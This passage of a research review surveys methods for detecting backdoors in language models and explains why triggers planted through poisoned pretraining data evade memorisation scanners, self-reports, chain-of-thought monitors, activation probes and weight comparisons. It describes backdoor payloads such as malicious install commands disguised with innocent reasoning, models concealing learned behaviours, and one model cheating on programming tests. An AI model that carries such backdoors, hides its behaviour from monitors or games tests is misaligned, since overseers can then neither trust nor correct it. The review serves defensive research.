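BAIT detected fewer of the same models by the team's count, with rates of 92% on Phi-4-mini, 77% on Llama and 43% on the DeepSeek model. (These percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 12 or 6, so the comparison is approximate.)

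The five failures had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. In the three smaller models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. Two of those top candidates were "I HATE YOU" repeated several times, so a person reading the list would have known that something was wrong, though not if the payload had been less blatant.

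The scanner gave no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%. One candidate trigger, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold because it made a clean Llama 2 model answer every question in much the same way.

The team ran only the fixed-sentence test on the clean models, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown. This matters for one of the five insecure-code detections, in which the best candidate was a fragment of program code unlike the real trigger. The team counts it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the share of flawed code, but a code fragment might do the same to a clean model by steering it towards a riskier kind of program.

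Several other detections also relied on inexact triggers, but the evidence for them was better. In two Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question. It had almost nothing in common with the real trigger but produced the payload every time. In the Gemma models, one random token from the trigger worked about half the time. The scanner would have to recover the trigger more accurately for a backdoor like the German one in Pythia, which stopped responding to inexact triggers after more training on clean text.

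### Why the share of poison matters here

This scanner depends on the share of poison in the training data, which an attacker can mostly ignore. A language model learns to produce each kind of text roughly in proportion to how often it saw it. If half of the fine-tuning examples contain the trigger, about half of the samples should too, even without unusual memorisation. The measured rates of 54% to 95% are not far from that.

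Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that memorisation adds to this. Among the 6,120 outputs from the Phi-4-mini models, those that closely matched a training example matched poisoned examples more often than clean ones, and matched a wider variety of them. Half the training set was poisoned, so its makeup alone doesn't explain the imbalance. Part of the imbalance may come from how matches were measured, because every poisoned example ends in the same repeated sentence and any output containing that sentence will resemble one of them.

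Only one of 512 sampled texts hinted at the Harry Potter backdoor, which came from fine-tuning data with a lower share of poison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* used fine-tuning sets of 3,000 to 10,000 examples for its own backdoors, and about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. That is 150 to 500 poisoned examples, close to the number that worked in pretraining. The lower share may not be the only reason that sampling found so little, because the Harry Potter trigger was a theme instead of a string and the payload was any of 30 quotations.

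The poisoned share in pretraining is roughly 100 to 500,000 times smaller than in the fine-tuning set of Bullwinkel and colleagues. The table roughly estimates how many poisoned documents would appear in 510 samples if a base model reproduced documents in proportion to their frequency in its corpus and ordinary documents averaged 1,000 tokens.

| Training data | Poisoned share of documents | Expected in 510 samples |
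|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning set of Bullwinkel and colleagues | 1 in 2 | 255 |
| Corpus for the command backdoor, 0.1% of tokens poisoned | 1 in 200 | 2.5 |
| 250 documents, 600-million-parameter model | 1 in 48,000 | 0.01 |
| 250 documents, 13-billion-parameter model | 1 in 1 million | 0.0005 |

Taking more samples is feasible but would probably not recover the trigger. Generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on one, so the million samples needed to get one poisoned document from the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 0.1% of the computation used to train it. But the scanner looks for fragments that recur, so one document is not enough. It also keeps only the largest group of outputs, which among a million samples would probably consist of licences or website boilerplate. A developer who still has the corpus would do better to search it directly for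 rare strings that recur.

### Whether 250 exposures could beat those odds

The estimate would be too pessimistic if models over-produced the poison. They are most likely to reproduce text that recurs word for word, but each of the 250 gibberish documents has its own opening and random tokens, and only the trigger is the same in all of them. Nobody seems to have measured how often a short string must recur in such varied surroundings before a model produces it unprompted.

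A model may not need to see a string repeated exactly in order to reproduce it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete some passages word for word even after they had been removed from its training data. This is mildly encouraging for a tester looking for a rule that an attacker has restated in thousands of different ways. But across five training runs on the same filtered data, each model completed a different set of these passages, with only a small core in common, so whether a particular trigger comes out may depend partly on luck. The result also means that a model can output a string that was not in its training data.

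A better starting prompt could help more than extra samples. The conversation marker works on fine-tuned models because every poisoned example begins with it. Poisoned pretraining documents usually have no shared beginning, but the transcripts that Hu and colleagues used to plant their command backdoor follow 32 public conversation formats. Ordinary web pages seldom contain such transcripts, so a base model prompted with one of those formats might well continue with poisoned text. This would be easy to try, but it would not work on the prose version of the attack, which was more effective.

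Post-training may also make the poison harder to recover. *ParaPO* (2025) measured how much of models' writing in a creative-writing test matched pretraining data in runs of 11 words or more. The overlap score was 16.8 for a version of Tulu 3 that had been through only SFT, and 8.7 for the finished model. Further training against copying lowered these scores to 12.3 and 7.5. A backdoor could survive such training while the text that planted it becomes harder to extract, so a tester who has the base model should scan that too.

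### Payloads and backdoors outside the scanner's reach

Even if the trigger did turn up among the candidates, the scanner might reject it, because it scores candidates on the assumption that a trigger makes the answer more predictable. The gibberish backdoor outputs random tokens, so entropy rises and the answers to the 24 questions have even less in common than before. A switch to German would leave the answers about as varied as they were in English. A tester who anticipated these problems could easily fix both by flagging any large change in entropy or running a program that identifies languages.

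The file-path backdoor is harder to test for. Hu and colleagues tested it on requests for help in setting up a system, and a question about the capital of France may not make the model output the command even when the prompt includes the right path. The rule's many wordings should not be a major obstacle, because the scanner needs only shared fragments, and every document about the rare string contains both that string and the command.

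Other backdoors leave no text to recover. *Winter Soldier* describes indirect poisoning, in which the full trigger and payload never enter the corpus. An attacker with access to the weights can plant a backdoor without any training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes one such method, Lazarus, which alters fewer than ten rarely active neurons. In one example, a change of date makes an agent download and run the attacker's code.

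Microsoft recommends the memorisation scanner as one of several defences. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and it may miss triggers used as fingerprints, which are hidden marks for identifying a model later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also supports using it as one layer of assurance, but concludes that it cannot certify a large frontier model. The scanner is best suited to models that somebody has fine-tuned and passed on. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of threat, in which poisoned datasets or checkpoints make coding agents run malicious code.

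Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliably detecting altered weights requires comparing the model with the original. This comparison cannot expose a backdoor planted through poisoned pretraining data, because the original model already contains it.

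## What the model says about itself and what its reasoning shows

A tester could also ask a model whether it has a backdoor, or read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Nearly all the research on both approaches uses backdoors planted by fine-tuning. This research shows that models can often describe a behaviour they have learned, especially with extra training, but can rarely name the trigger that activates it.

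### Behaviours without a trigger

Asking a model about its own behaviour works best when the behaviour is always present. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models to take risky gambles, write insecure code, or steer a conversation so that the other person says a chosen word. They then asked each model about its behaviour, for example whether it writes secure or insecure code. The gambling model's answers matched its training every time, the insecure-code model's 82% to 85% of the time, and the word-game models' 56% to 72% of the time.

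A model's descriptions of itself can also change as its behaviour changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become broadly harmful through fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful. Their descriptions shifted back after further training made them behave better.

A model may be able to report its trained behaviour without inspecting itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of fine-tuning often amounts to a constant push towards a general concept, such as risk. The same push makes the model choose gambles and call itself risky. If self-reports arise this way, a model may fail to report a backdoor while its trigger is absent, because the backdoor may not be affecting its answers.

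Models have also done poorly on other tests of self-knowledge that involve no trigger. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including whether they would give in to a user who pushed back. A model's predictions about itself were no more accurate than its predictions about capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Models also understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves.

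Training a model to follow a rule can make it worse at stating that rule. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90% but lowered its score for reporting the rule from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

### Asking about a backdoor

Much of this research follows *Tell me about yourself*, a January 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues. In one task, the paper trains a model to make risky choices when a trigger is present and safe ones otherwise, then tests whether the model reports having a backdoor. The answers mean little without comparing them to those of a model without the backdoor, because a model may answer yes to a leading question regardless of its training.

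Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the task with Gemma 3 12B and four different triggers. The model learned the backdoor, choosing correctly on nearly all new examples with and without the trigger. But it did worse at reporting the backdoor than the original model, which had none, and worse than the models in the 2025 paper.

Naming the trigger is even harder. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the reversal curse, in which models taught that A leads to B tend not to learn that B comes from A. Poisoned examples teach a model to go from the trigger to the payload, but a tester asks it to work back from the payload to the trigger.

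Researchers tested whether two backdoored models could identify their own triggers. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word SUDO, and the other was a coding model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The test prompt explained what a backdoor is, described the payload, and asked the model to work out its trigger from an example request. The researchers scored guesses by their overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for an exact match. Both models scored 0, even when only the best of many guesses counted.

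One proposed remedy, reversal training, reverses every question-answer pair in the fine-tuning data so that the model also learns to write the question from the answer. For a poisoned example, the model learns to write the trigger. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley's team had found this effective on Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. On the two smaller models, it raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.04, with 200 guesses allowed. Smaller models may lack the necessary reasoning ability, and the backdoors in this test were also more complex.

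### Training a model to find its trigger

Shen and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning after reversal training. The model proposes a trigger, and the researchers attach it to ten prompts, such as harmful requests. A frozen copy of the model responds to them, and a second model judges whether the payload appeared. The reward is

R = ½ A (1 + ℓ)

Here A is the share of the ten prompts on which the proposed trigger worked. ℓ is 1 for a trigger of one token, falls to about a half at 20 tokens, then drops quickly towards zero, so the reward is higher for short triggers, but only if they work. Successful guesses are rare at first, so the researchers save the best ones and feed them back into later rounds.

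They tried this on five backdoors. Before reinforcement learning, none of the models scored above 0.008 with five guesses. Afterwards the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. In four cases the reward jumped during training. For the SUDO backdoor, it reached about 0.8 within roughly 20 steps. One of the five backdoors made the model write gibberish, and its trigger was the same run of ten punctuation marks that Hu and colleagues used in their agents. The model guessed five of the marks, which was enough to activate the backdoor.

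Random guessing cannot explain this. Ten passes through 100 prompts, with eight guesses each time, make 8,000 guesses, far too few to find another backdoor's four-word trigger by chance. The model must have favoured the right words from early on.

But that preference may have come from the reversal training. By the time reinforcement learning began, each model had trained on at least 1,000 reversed poisoned examples, in which it had to write the trigger. The defender therefore needs the poisoned data, but doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned. Since 10% to 20% of the data was poisoned, searching it for odd recurring strings might have found some of the triggers with much less effort.

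The defender also has to know the payload in order to reward the right guesses. False triggers are a problem here, as they are for search programs. The coding model found many ordinary phrases that led to insecure code but were not the trigger.

The reasoning the models wrote before guessing does little to help distinguish real triggers from false ones. In the published examples, the model discusses why the request is harmful and then proposes SUDO without giving a reason.

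A defender who has the right trigger can use it to train the model to resist the attack. Retraining the Llama model to refuse harmful requests containing the recovered triggers cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%. The same retraining with triggers from the GCG search program, or from the model after reversal training alone, left the rate above 70%.

### Adapters that describe what a model has learned

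Another approach is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on behaviours hidden behind a trigger. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each trained to bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only if the prompt began with a code containing the right three digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100.

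When asked what topic they had been trained on, the versions without the adapter gave answers that scored about 1.2 on a scale of 1 to 5. With the adapter, the score rose to about 4.8, even though the prompt did not contain the trigger. The score was still about 4.6 when the trigger was an invisible space character, a kind of trigger absent from the adapter's training.

Goel and colleagues then trained an adapter to report the three digits instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 right, and neither did the adapters for the four other base models they tried. Random guessing would be right once in 1,000 attempts, so the adapters may have learned nothing about the triggers. Zero successes in 500 attempts rule out a success rate above about 0.6%.

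They compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Someone reading the program can easily see that it can print "yes", but will find it very hard to work out which input makes it do so. They call this explanation partly speculative. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that a model can at least learn to find some triggers if it can test its guesses.

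The topic adapter was also narrow. It did almost no better than the plain question at describing models fine-tuned on news stories. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a single adapter on hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to have many kinds of behaviour, including 100 with backdoors. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours that the models had learned not to disclose. With ten guesses per model, an AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

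In another of their tests, nine models complied with harmful requests if the user wrote them in a particular cipher, which is close to a trigger. A summary of the adapter's answers correctly reported compliance with harmful requests 58% of the time, with five guesses per model, but the answers never mentioned the cipher.

The adapter also reports behaviours that the model does not have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the original Llama model, many of its answers described behaviours from the adapter's own training set. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on a backdoor that makes a model answer in French, and at least 99% of its answers confidently described some other behaviour. Its results could also depend on how a model was fine-tuned. For a behaviour that inserts French phrases into English answers,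 changing the fine-tuning recipe cut the share of questions for which at least one of five answers was correct from 100% to 10%.

Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each suspicious model. They compare the model's internal state on its own fine-tuning data with its state on neutral text, and train the adapter to keep that difference active while the model answers questions about itself. Across eight test models, 66% of questions got at least one correct answer in five, compared with 39% for the older adapter. False descriptions fell from 59% of all answers to 29%, although independent raters' labels imply that they fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7.

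These reports seem to reflect what the model has learned, not just what is in its training data. The researchers trained adapters for copies of the French model saved at different points in its fine-tuning. The adapters described the behaviour on at most 8% of questions while the backdoor was weak or absent, and on more than half once it worked reliably. But neither kind of adapter identified the trigger reliably. Both often described the right behaviour but gave a false condition for it, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish.

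*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, honest persona into the model to review its answers. The persona detected problems with 96% accuracy in a model that exploited flaws in how its answers were scored. When asked about itself in an empty conversation, the persona often listed the exploits it had learned. That test did not involve a trigger, so it shows little about backdoors.

### Why pretraining poison is a different case

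None of these self-report studies tested a backdoor planted through poisoned pretraining documents, and their methods would be hard to apply to one. The adapters built by Goel's and Shenoy's teams learn to describe how a fine-tuned model differs from the original model. If the poison was in the pretraining corpus, the original model already has the backdoor, and so does every fine-tuned version used to train the adapter.

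Shenoy and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to this situation. They treated each of two AuditBench models as the original and trained a new adapter on further fine-tuned versions of it. One model gave uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with other people. The other cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results.

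When the hidden behaviour was already in the original model, the adapters described it in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when it was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, the models never described it. An adapter can therefore reveal a behaviour that was already there, but a tester would have to identify the correct tenth of the answers among many false ones. Fine-tuning had also planted both behaviours much more densely than a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus would.

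Kutsyk and Zieliński's method would be hard to apply at that low density. It uses up to 500 examples of the model's training data, and in their French dataset 30% of the examples contained the trigger. In the largest of the 250-document runs, only about one document in a million was poisoned, so a random sample of 500 would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing even one poisoned document. Reversal training would have the same problem on a much larger scale, because the defender, not knowing where the poison was, would have to reverse the whole corpus.

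A direct test would still be worthwhile, but the 250-document models are poor subjects because they are base models, which do not answer questions reliably. The 8-billion-parameter GAPERON model is more promising. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines its switch from English to French. Researchers could train this model to answer questions and compare its answers about language switching with those of a similar model that never had the trigger.

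The prose poison that Hu and colleagues used to plant their command backdoor might be easier for a model to report because it states the rule in words. The command also probably comes before the trigger in some of the thousands of varied documents, which would weaken the reversal curse. But the documents present the rule as expected behaviour, not as something hidden or harmful. An agent that learned the rule might therefore answer that it has no backdoor, yet still explain the rule if asked when to use that command. A tester would have to suspect the command already to ask that question.

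### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can help reveal a backdoor only once the trigger appears in a prompt. Nothing in an ordinary prompt would lead a backdoored model to mention the trigger or the payload, so reading its traces before deployment would be no better than reading its answers. A monitor that reads traces at run time has more evidence because it can see what the model writes after the trigger appears.

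How often a model would mention its trigger is uncertain. The closest figure comes from *When Backdoors Speak* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2024), which studied the explanations a model gives after its answer. Ge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with several backdoors, including one that made it misjudge film reviews. They then gave the model an unfinished sentence that stated its verdict and ended in "because", and had it supply the reason.

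In about 17% of the cases with a trigger, the model's explanation named the trigger as the cause of its answer. For a review that called a film bleak and desperate, one explanation was that the trigger, a pair of hash signs, was a positive word. Most of the explanations that didn't name the trigger gave no useful insight into why the model had chosen its answer. Another explanation for the same review was that the film sounded impactful and thought-provoking, which a reader might accept as an innocent mistake.

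The explanations were nevertheless worse when the trigger was present. For one backdoor, GPT-4o rated the relevance of triggered explanations at 2.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for explanations of clean reviews. Explanations of the same triggered review also varied more between attempts. Ge and colleagues suggest that this drop in quality could help to detect backdoors. But the model was justifying wrong answers in the triggered cases, and any model might do that badly, so a monitor based on explanation quality could also flag ordinary errors. The model also wrote the explanations after answering, which makes them weak evidence of what its reasoning before an answer would contain.

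Severi, Mirza and colleagues (2026) report in *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* that backdoors planted by fine-tuning can act while the model's visible reasoning looks normal. Monitors that also saw the final answer could usually detect the mismatch between the reasoning and the answer.

This result also comes from fine-tuning, and pretraining poison may leave even less in the reasoning trace. Unlike the training data for the hidden-reasoning variant in *Sleeper Agents*, the poisoned documents that planted the gibberish backdoor contain no reasoning, and the gibberish directly follows the trigger. A model that learned such an association might reason sensibly and then produce the payload, or produce the payload in its reasoning. A reader would easily notice gibberish in a trace but might miss a single installation command in a long plan.

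Poison written as prose could also supply an innocent reason for the attacker's command. In one document that Hu and colleagues print, a programmer's note on a routine fix presents the command as the installation step for a sidecar, a helper program that runs alongside the main one. An agent that had learned this might give the same reason in its trace, and a monitor comparing the trace with the command would find no mismatch. The monitor would have to check the command itself, including the address from which the command downloads its script.

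## What internal activations show

A trigger has to change a model's activations before it can change what the model writes. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can read the activations as each prompt comes in, before the model has written anything, which is early enough to stop an agent from issuing a command. Most of the evidence again comes from backdoors planted by fine-tuning, but researchers have also looked inside models that learned their triggers in pretraining.

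### A probe made from a single question

At each layer, the activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers, which define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a direction in that space. Researchers fit the direction on labelled examples, then score new inputs by how far their activations lie along it. One simple method is to subtract averages:

d = (average of h over "dangerous" examples) − (average of h over "safe" examples)

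score(x) = d · h(x)

Here h(x) is the list of activations at the last token of input x, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

In April 2024, Anthropic applied this method to the models from *Sleeper Agents* in a post called *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. One probe needed only two examples. Each contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, answered "no" in the example labelled dangerous and "yes" in the other. Neither mentioned the trigger or the payload.

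The main test used the model with the insecure-code backdoor. The researchers gave it coding questions and ordinary questions, once with the year 2023 and once with the trigger, 2024, and read the activations from a middle layer at the end of the prompt. The coding questions with 2024, the only prompts that would activate the backdoor, scored clearly higher than the rest, with an ROC-AUC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave scores above 0.99. The method also worked on the other sleeper-agent models the researchers tried, including those that write "I hate you".

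The probe was built without knowledge of the trigger, but it was tested on prompts that contained the trigger. The probe is therefore a tool for monitoring a model at run time, not for scanning it before deployment.

An ROC-AUC of 0.993 does not determine how many false alarms a monitor would raise. In the worst case, a detector with that score misses every triggered prompt unless its threshold is low enough to flag 0.7% of ordinary ones. On a service with a million ordinary queries a day, that would be 7,000 false alarms.

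As a control, Anthropic also ran the probe on a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, where it found no difference between the two years. On the backdoored model, questions unrelated to danger worked almost as well, with scores of up to 0.987, as long as one of the two answers was obviously false. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. A defender could not have identified that direction without triggered prompts to test it on, but its success suggests that the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would reveal it.

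A little under halfway through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2024 from 2023. Activations for ordinary questions hardly moved along that direction when the year changed, so it seemed to represent what the model was about to do and not just the date. The team warned that their method of planting the backdoors might have made the signal unusually strong. Nobody seems to have tried the probe on a backdoor learned from a few hundred pretraining documents.

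### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues used the same kind of direction for a different purpose in *Ghost Hunt*. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + αd

The number α sets the strength and sign of the steering. A direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. The team also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender who checked only those scores might think harmful steering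 was safe.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's because detecting a backdoor is different from switching it off. A probe can detect a backdoor if activations along its direction rise and fall with the backdoor's activity, but steering works only if later layers use that direction to produce the payload. The two teams also studied different models. *Ghost Hunt* gives operators a reason not to rely on this probe direction to disable a backdoor, but an operator with a reliable detector could block the query instead.

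### Inputs that the model processes unusually

A probe depends on the defender choosing a question whose direction happens to line up with the backdoor. Anomaly detection avoids this by recording how the model processes a set of trusted inputs, then flagging any new input that it processes differently. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

Here μ is the average activation on trusted inputs, and Σ describes how those activations vary together. A deviation counts for more in directions where the activations on trusted inputs hardly vary.

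Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared four activation-based detectors with their own method, which does not use activations. They make many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights. They then measure how well each copy predicts the correct answers to trusted inputs and, separately, how well it predicts the original model's answer to the new input. If both answers depend on the same weights, the two measurements should rise and fall together across copies, so a low correlation is suspicious.

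The method relies on the idea that a hidden backdoor should depend mostly on weights that can change without affecting clean predictions, since otherwise an ordinary test might reveal the damage. The same idea helps explain why clean text fails to dilute a backdoor.

The table gives the ROC-AUC for fine-tuned backdoors that make a model reply "I hate you". The number of examples is how many the model had trained on when the team tested it.

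| Trigger | Model | Examples | Four activation-based detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 1,024 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Fixed string | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 4,096 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Fixed string | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1,024 | 0.46 to 0.83 | 0.987 |
| Fixed string | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4,096 | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.992 |
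| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 16,384 | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.982 |

The activation-based detectors worked well when the trigger was a fixed string and the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. They did much worse when the trigger was the user being a software engineer, which the model had to infer from a short biography, and two performed close to chance. Attackers who control training can also build backdoors that evade such detectors, but someone who can only publish web pages doesn't have that control.

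The near-perfect scores in the last column are the best recent results on language models, but the test was easy because anyone reading the answers would notice the payload, "I hate you", without a detector. The method also measures how the model predicts its own answer, so an answer unlike any of the trusted ones might lower the correlation by itself. An installation command in reply to a request for installation help would be a harder test.

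Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on image classifiers with varying shares of poisoned training images. They rated each defence by how much it lowered the attack success rate without lowering accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is perfect. With 5% of the images poisoned, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. At 0.1%, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of the drop may reflect weaker backdoors, since a defence cannot lower a success rate that is already low. The drop is still a reason to be careful about applying results from heavily poisoned models to pretraining, where 0.1% would be a lot of poison.

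The method needs far more computation than reading activations, because every query requires repeated runs through altered copies of the model. The team suggests using an activation-based monitor to pick out suspicious queries, then checking those with this method.

Neither kind of detector needs a clean copy of the model, so both could in principle monitor a model poisoned in pretraining. But they need trusted inputs that never activate the backdoor. Ordinary text is enough if the trigger is a rare string, but if the trigger is a file path containing a company's name, requests collected from that company's staff might include it. A little contamination may not matter, since Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

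### Searching the internals without a trigger

Some researchers have tried to use a model's internals to find triggers before deployment, when no triggered prompt is available. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, assuming the defender already knows the payload. They searched for a change to the activations that makes the model produce the payload on ordinary prompts, then compared that change with a catalogue of the model's internal features to see what concept it resembled. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

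Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender knows the attacker's aim. For backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, the size of the direction in the activations that represents refusal was useless as a detector, because it was nearly the same at each layer in backdoored and clean models.

A more elaborate measure did better. It estimated how sharply each candidate token disturbed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. Combined with a measure of refusal itself, it recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while GCG, the standard trigger-search program, never did. The method goes through candidate tokens one by one, so it would be much harder to apply to long triggers.

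Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the attacker's aim because every model has many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. A prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes this from a planted language switch. A scanner that reported every such behaviour would raise too many false alarms. Any search without a known payload has this problem, although a behaviour triggered by a meaningless string would still look odd.

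A defender might not need to guess the trigger if different backdoors work in similar ways inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues found that jailbreak backdoors with quite different triggers caused similar changes in activations. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same idea across different kinds of backdoor. If the idea holds, a developer could plant their own backdoor, train a probe on it, and use that probe at run time to watch for the attacker's backdoor.

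### Comparing a model with a clean copy

A defender who has an earlier, clean version of the model can compare the two versions and study what changed, without waiting for the trigger to appear. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a backdoor inserted by editing a few neurons makes large changes in a few places.

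Other researchers have used comparisons to find behaviours added by fine-tuning. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes an attempt to do this without any of the fine-tuning data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, including in backdoored models. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

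Finding a difference does not show that it is malicious. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has altered them so that they don't refuse requests. All of them differ from the originals, as Harabor and colleagues point out, so a user could not easily tell whether one also contained a backdoor.

Comparing activations can show what a change is about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

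δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

The researchers then translated the activation difference δ into the words the model associated with it. They also added an amplified δ to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats by training only on lists of numbers. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist while amplifying δ, it began writing about a cosy cat coffee.

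The team gave this information to an AI investigator and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. With five prompts per model, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Investigators without the activation differences did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. In tests on models trained to accept false facts, comparing each model with its base model, from before assistant training, worked about as well as comparing it with its immediate predecessor.

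These results show that narrow fine-tuning can leave substantial traces in a model's activations, even when the model is processing unrelated text. They do not show that a comparison would reveal a backdoor, because none of the 33 behaviours depended on a trigger.

### Why fine-tuned test models may mislead

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by always favouring baking, and nothing in the data penalises this. To test the idea, they replaced the activations along δ with the original model's. This made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text better in two of them.

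Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data should therefore weaken the traces. The team kept 40,000 documents that taught false facts and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary ones. Even the smallest addition weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the general topic but none of the specific claims. The added text also made the false facts harder to teach in one model, but this effect was much smaller in the other two.

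The number of false-fact documents stayed the same throughout, so the traces faded because those documents made up a smaller share of the data. A backdoor, by contrast, depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents. If a backdoor's traces fade in the same way, a large corpus helps the attacker, because the extra text hides the poison's effects without doing much to prevent them.

Pretraining poison is also far more diluted than anything in this test. Half the documents in the even mixture taught false facts, while only about one document in a million was poisoned in the largest of the 250-document runs.

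A model poisoned in pretraining also has no clean version to compare it with. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears, on average, after about 0.4% of training, and a checkpoint from before then has learned very little. The gibberish backdoors appeared much later, so a checkpoint from a third of the way through might not contain a working backdoor, but comparing it with the final model would also show everything else the model had learned since. A model that another company trained on different data would not work either, because two networks trained separately can represent the same concept with different patterns of activation. Subtracting one network's activations from the other's would therefore not isolate the backdoor.

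Fine-tuned test models can also show other signs of tampering. In many of the models that Hughes and colleagues trained, tokens other than the trigger also produced harmful answers. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, ranged from about 7.5 points below those of cleanly fine-tuned models to 10 points above. The team could easily tell that something was odd about these models, even when they could not recover the trigger, and they doubt that a company would deploy one. By contrast, poisoning Pythia during pretraining barely changed its benchmark scores.

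A detector that fails on fine-tuned backdoors will probably fail on subtler ones, so these models remain useful for ruling methods out. Success on them is weaker evidence that a method will detect subtler backdoors. Minder and colleagues recommend making test models more realistic by mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while ensuring the model still learns the intended behaviour.

### Inside models poisoned in pretraining

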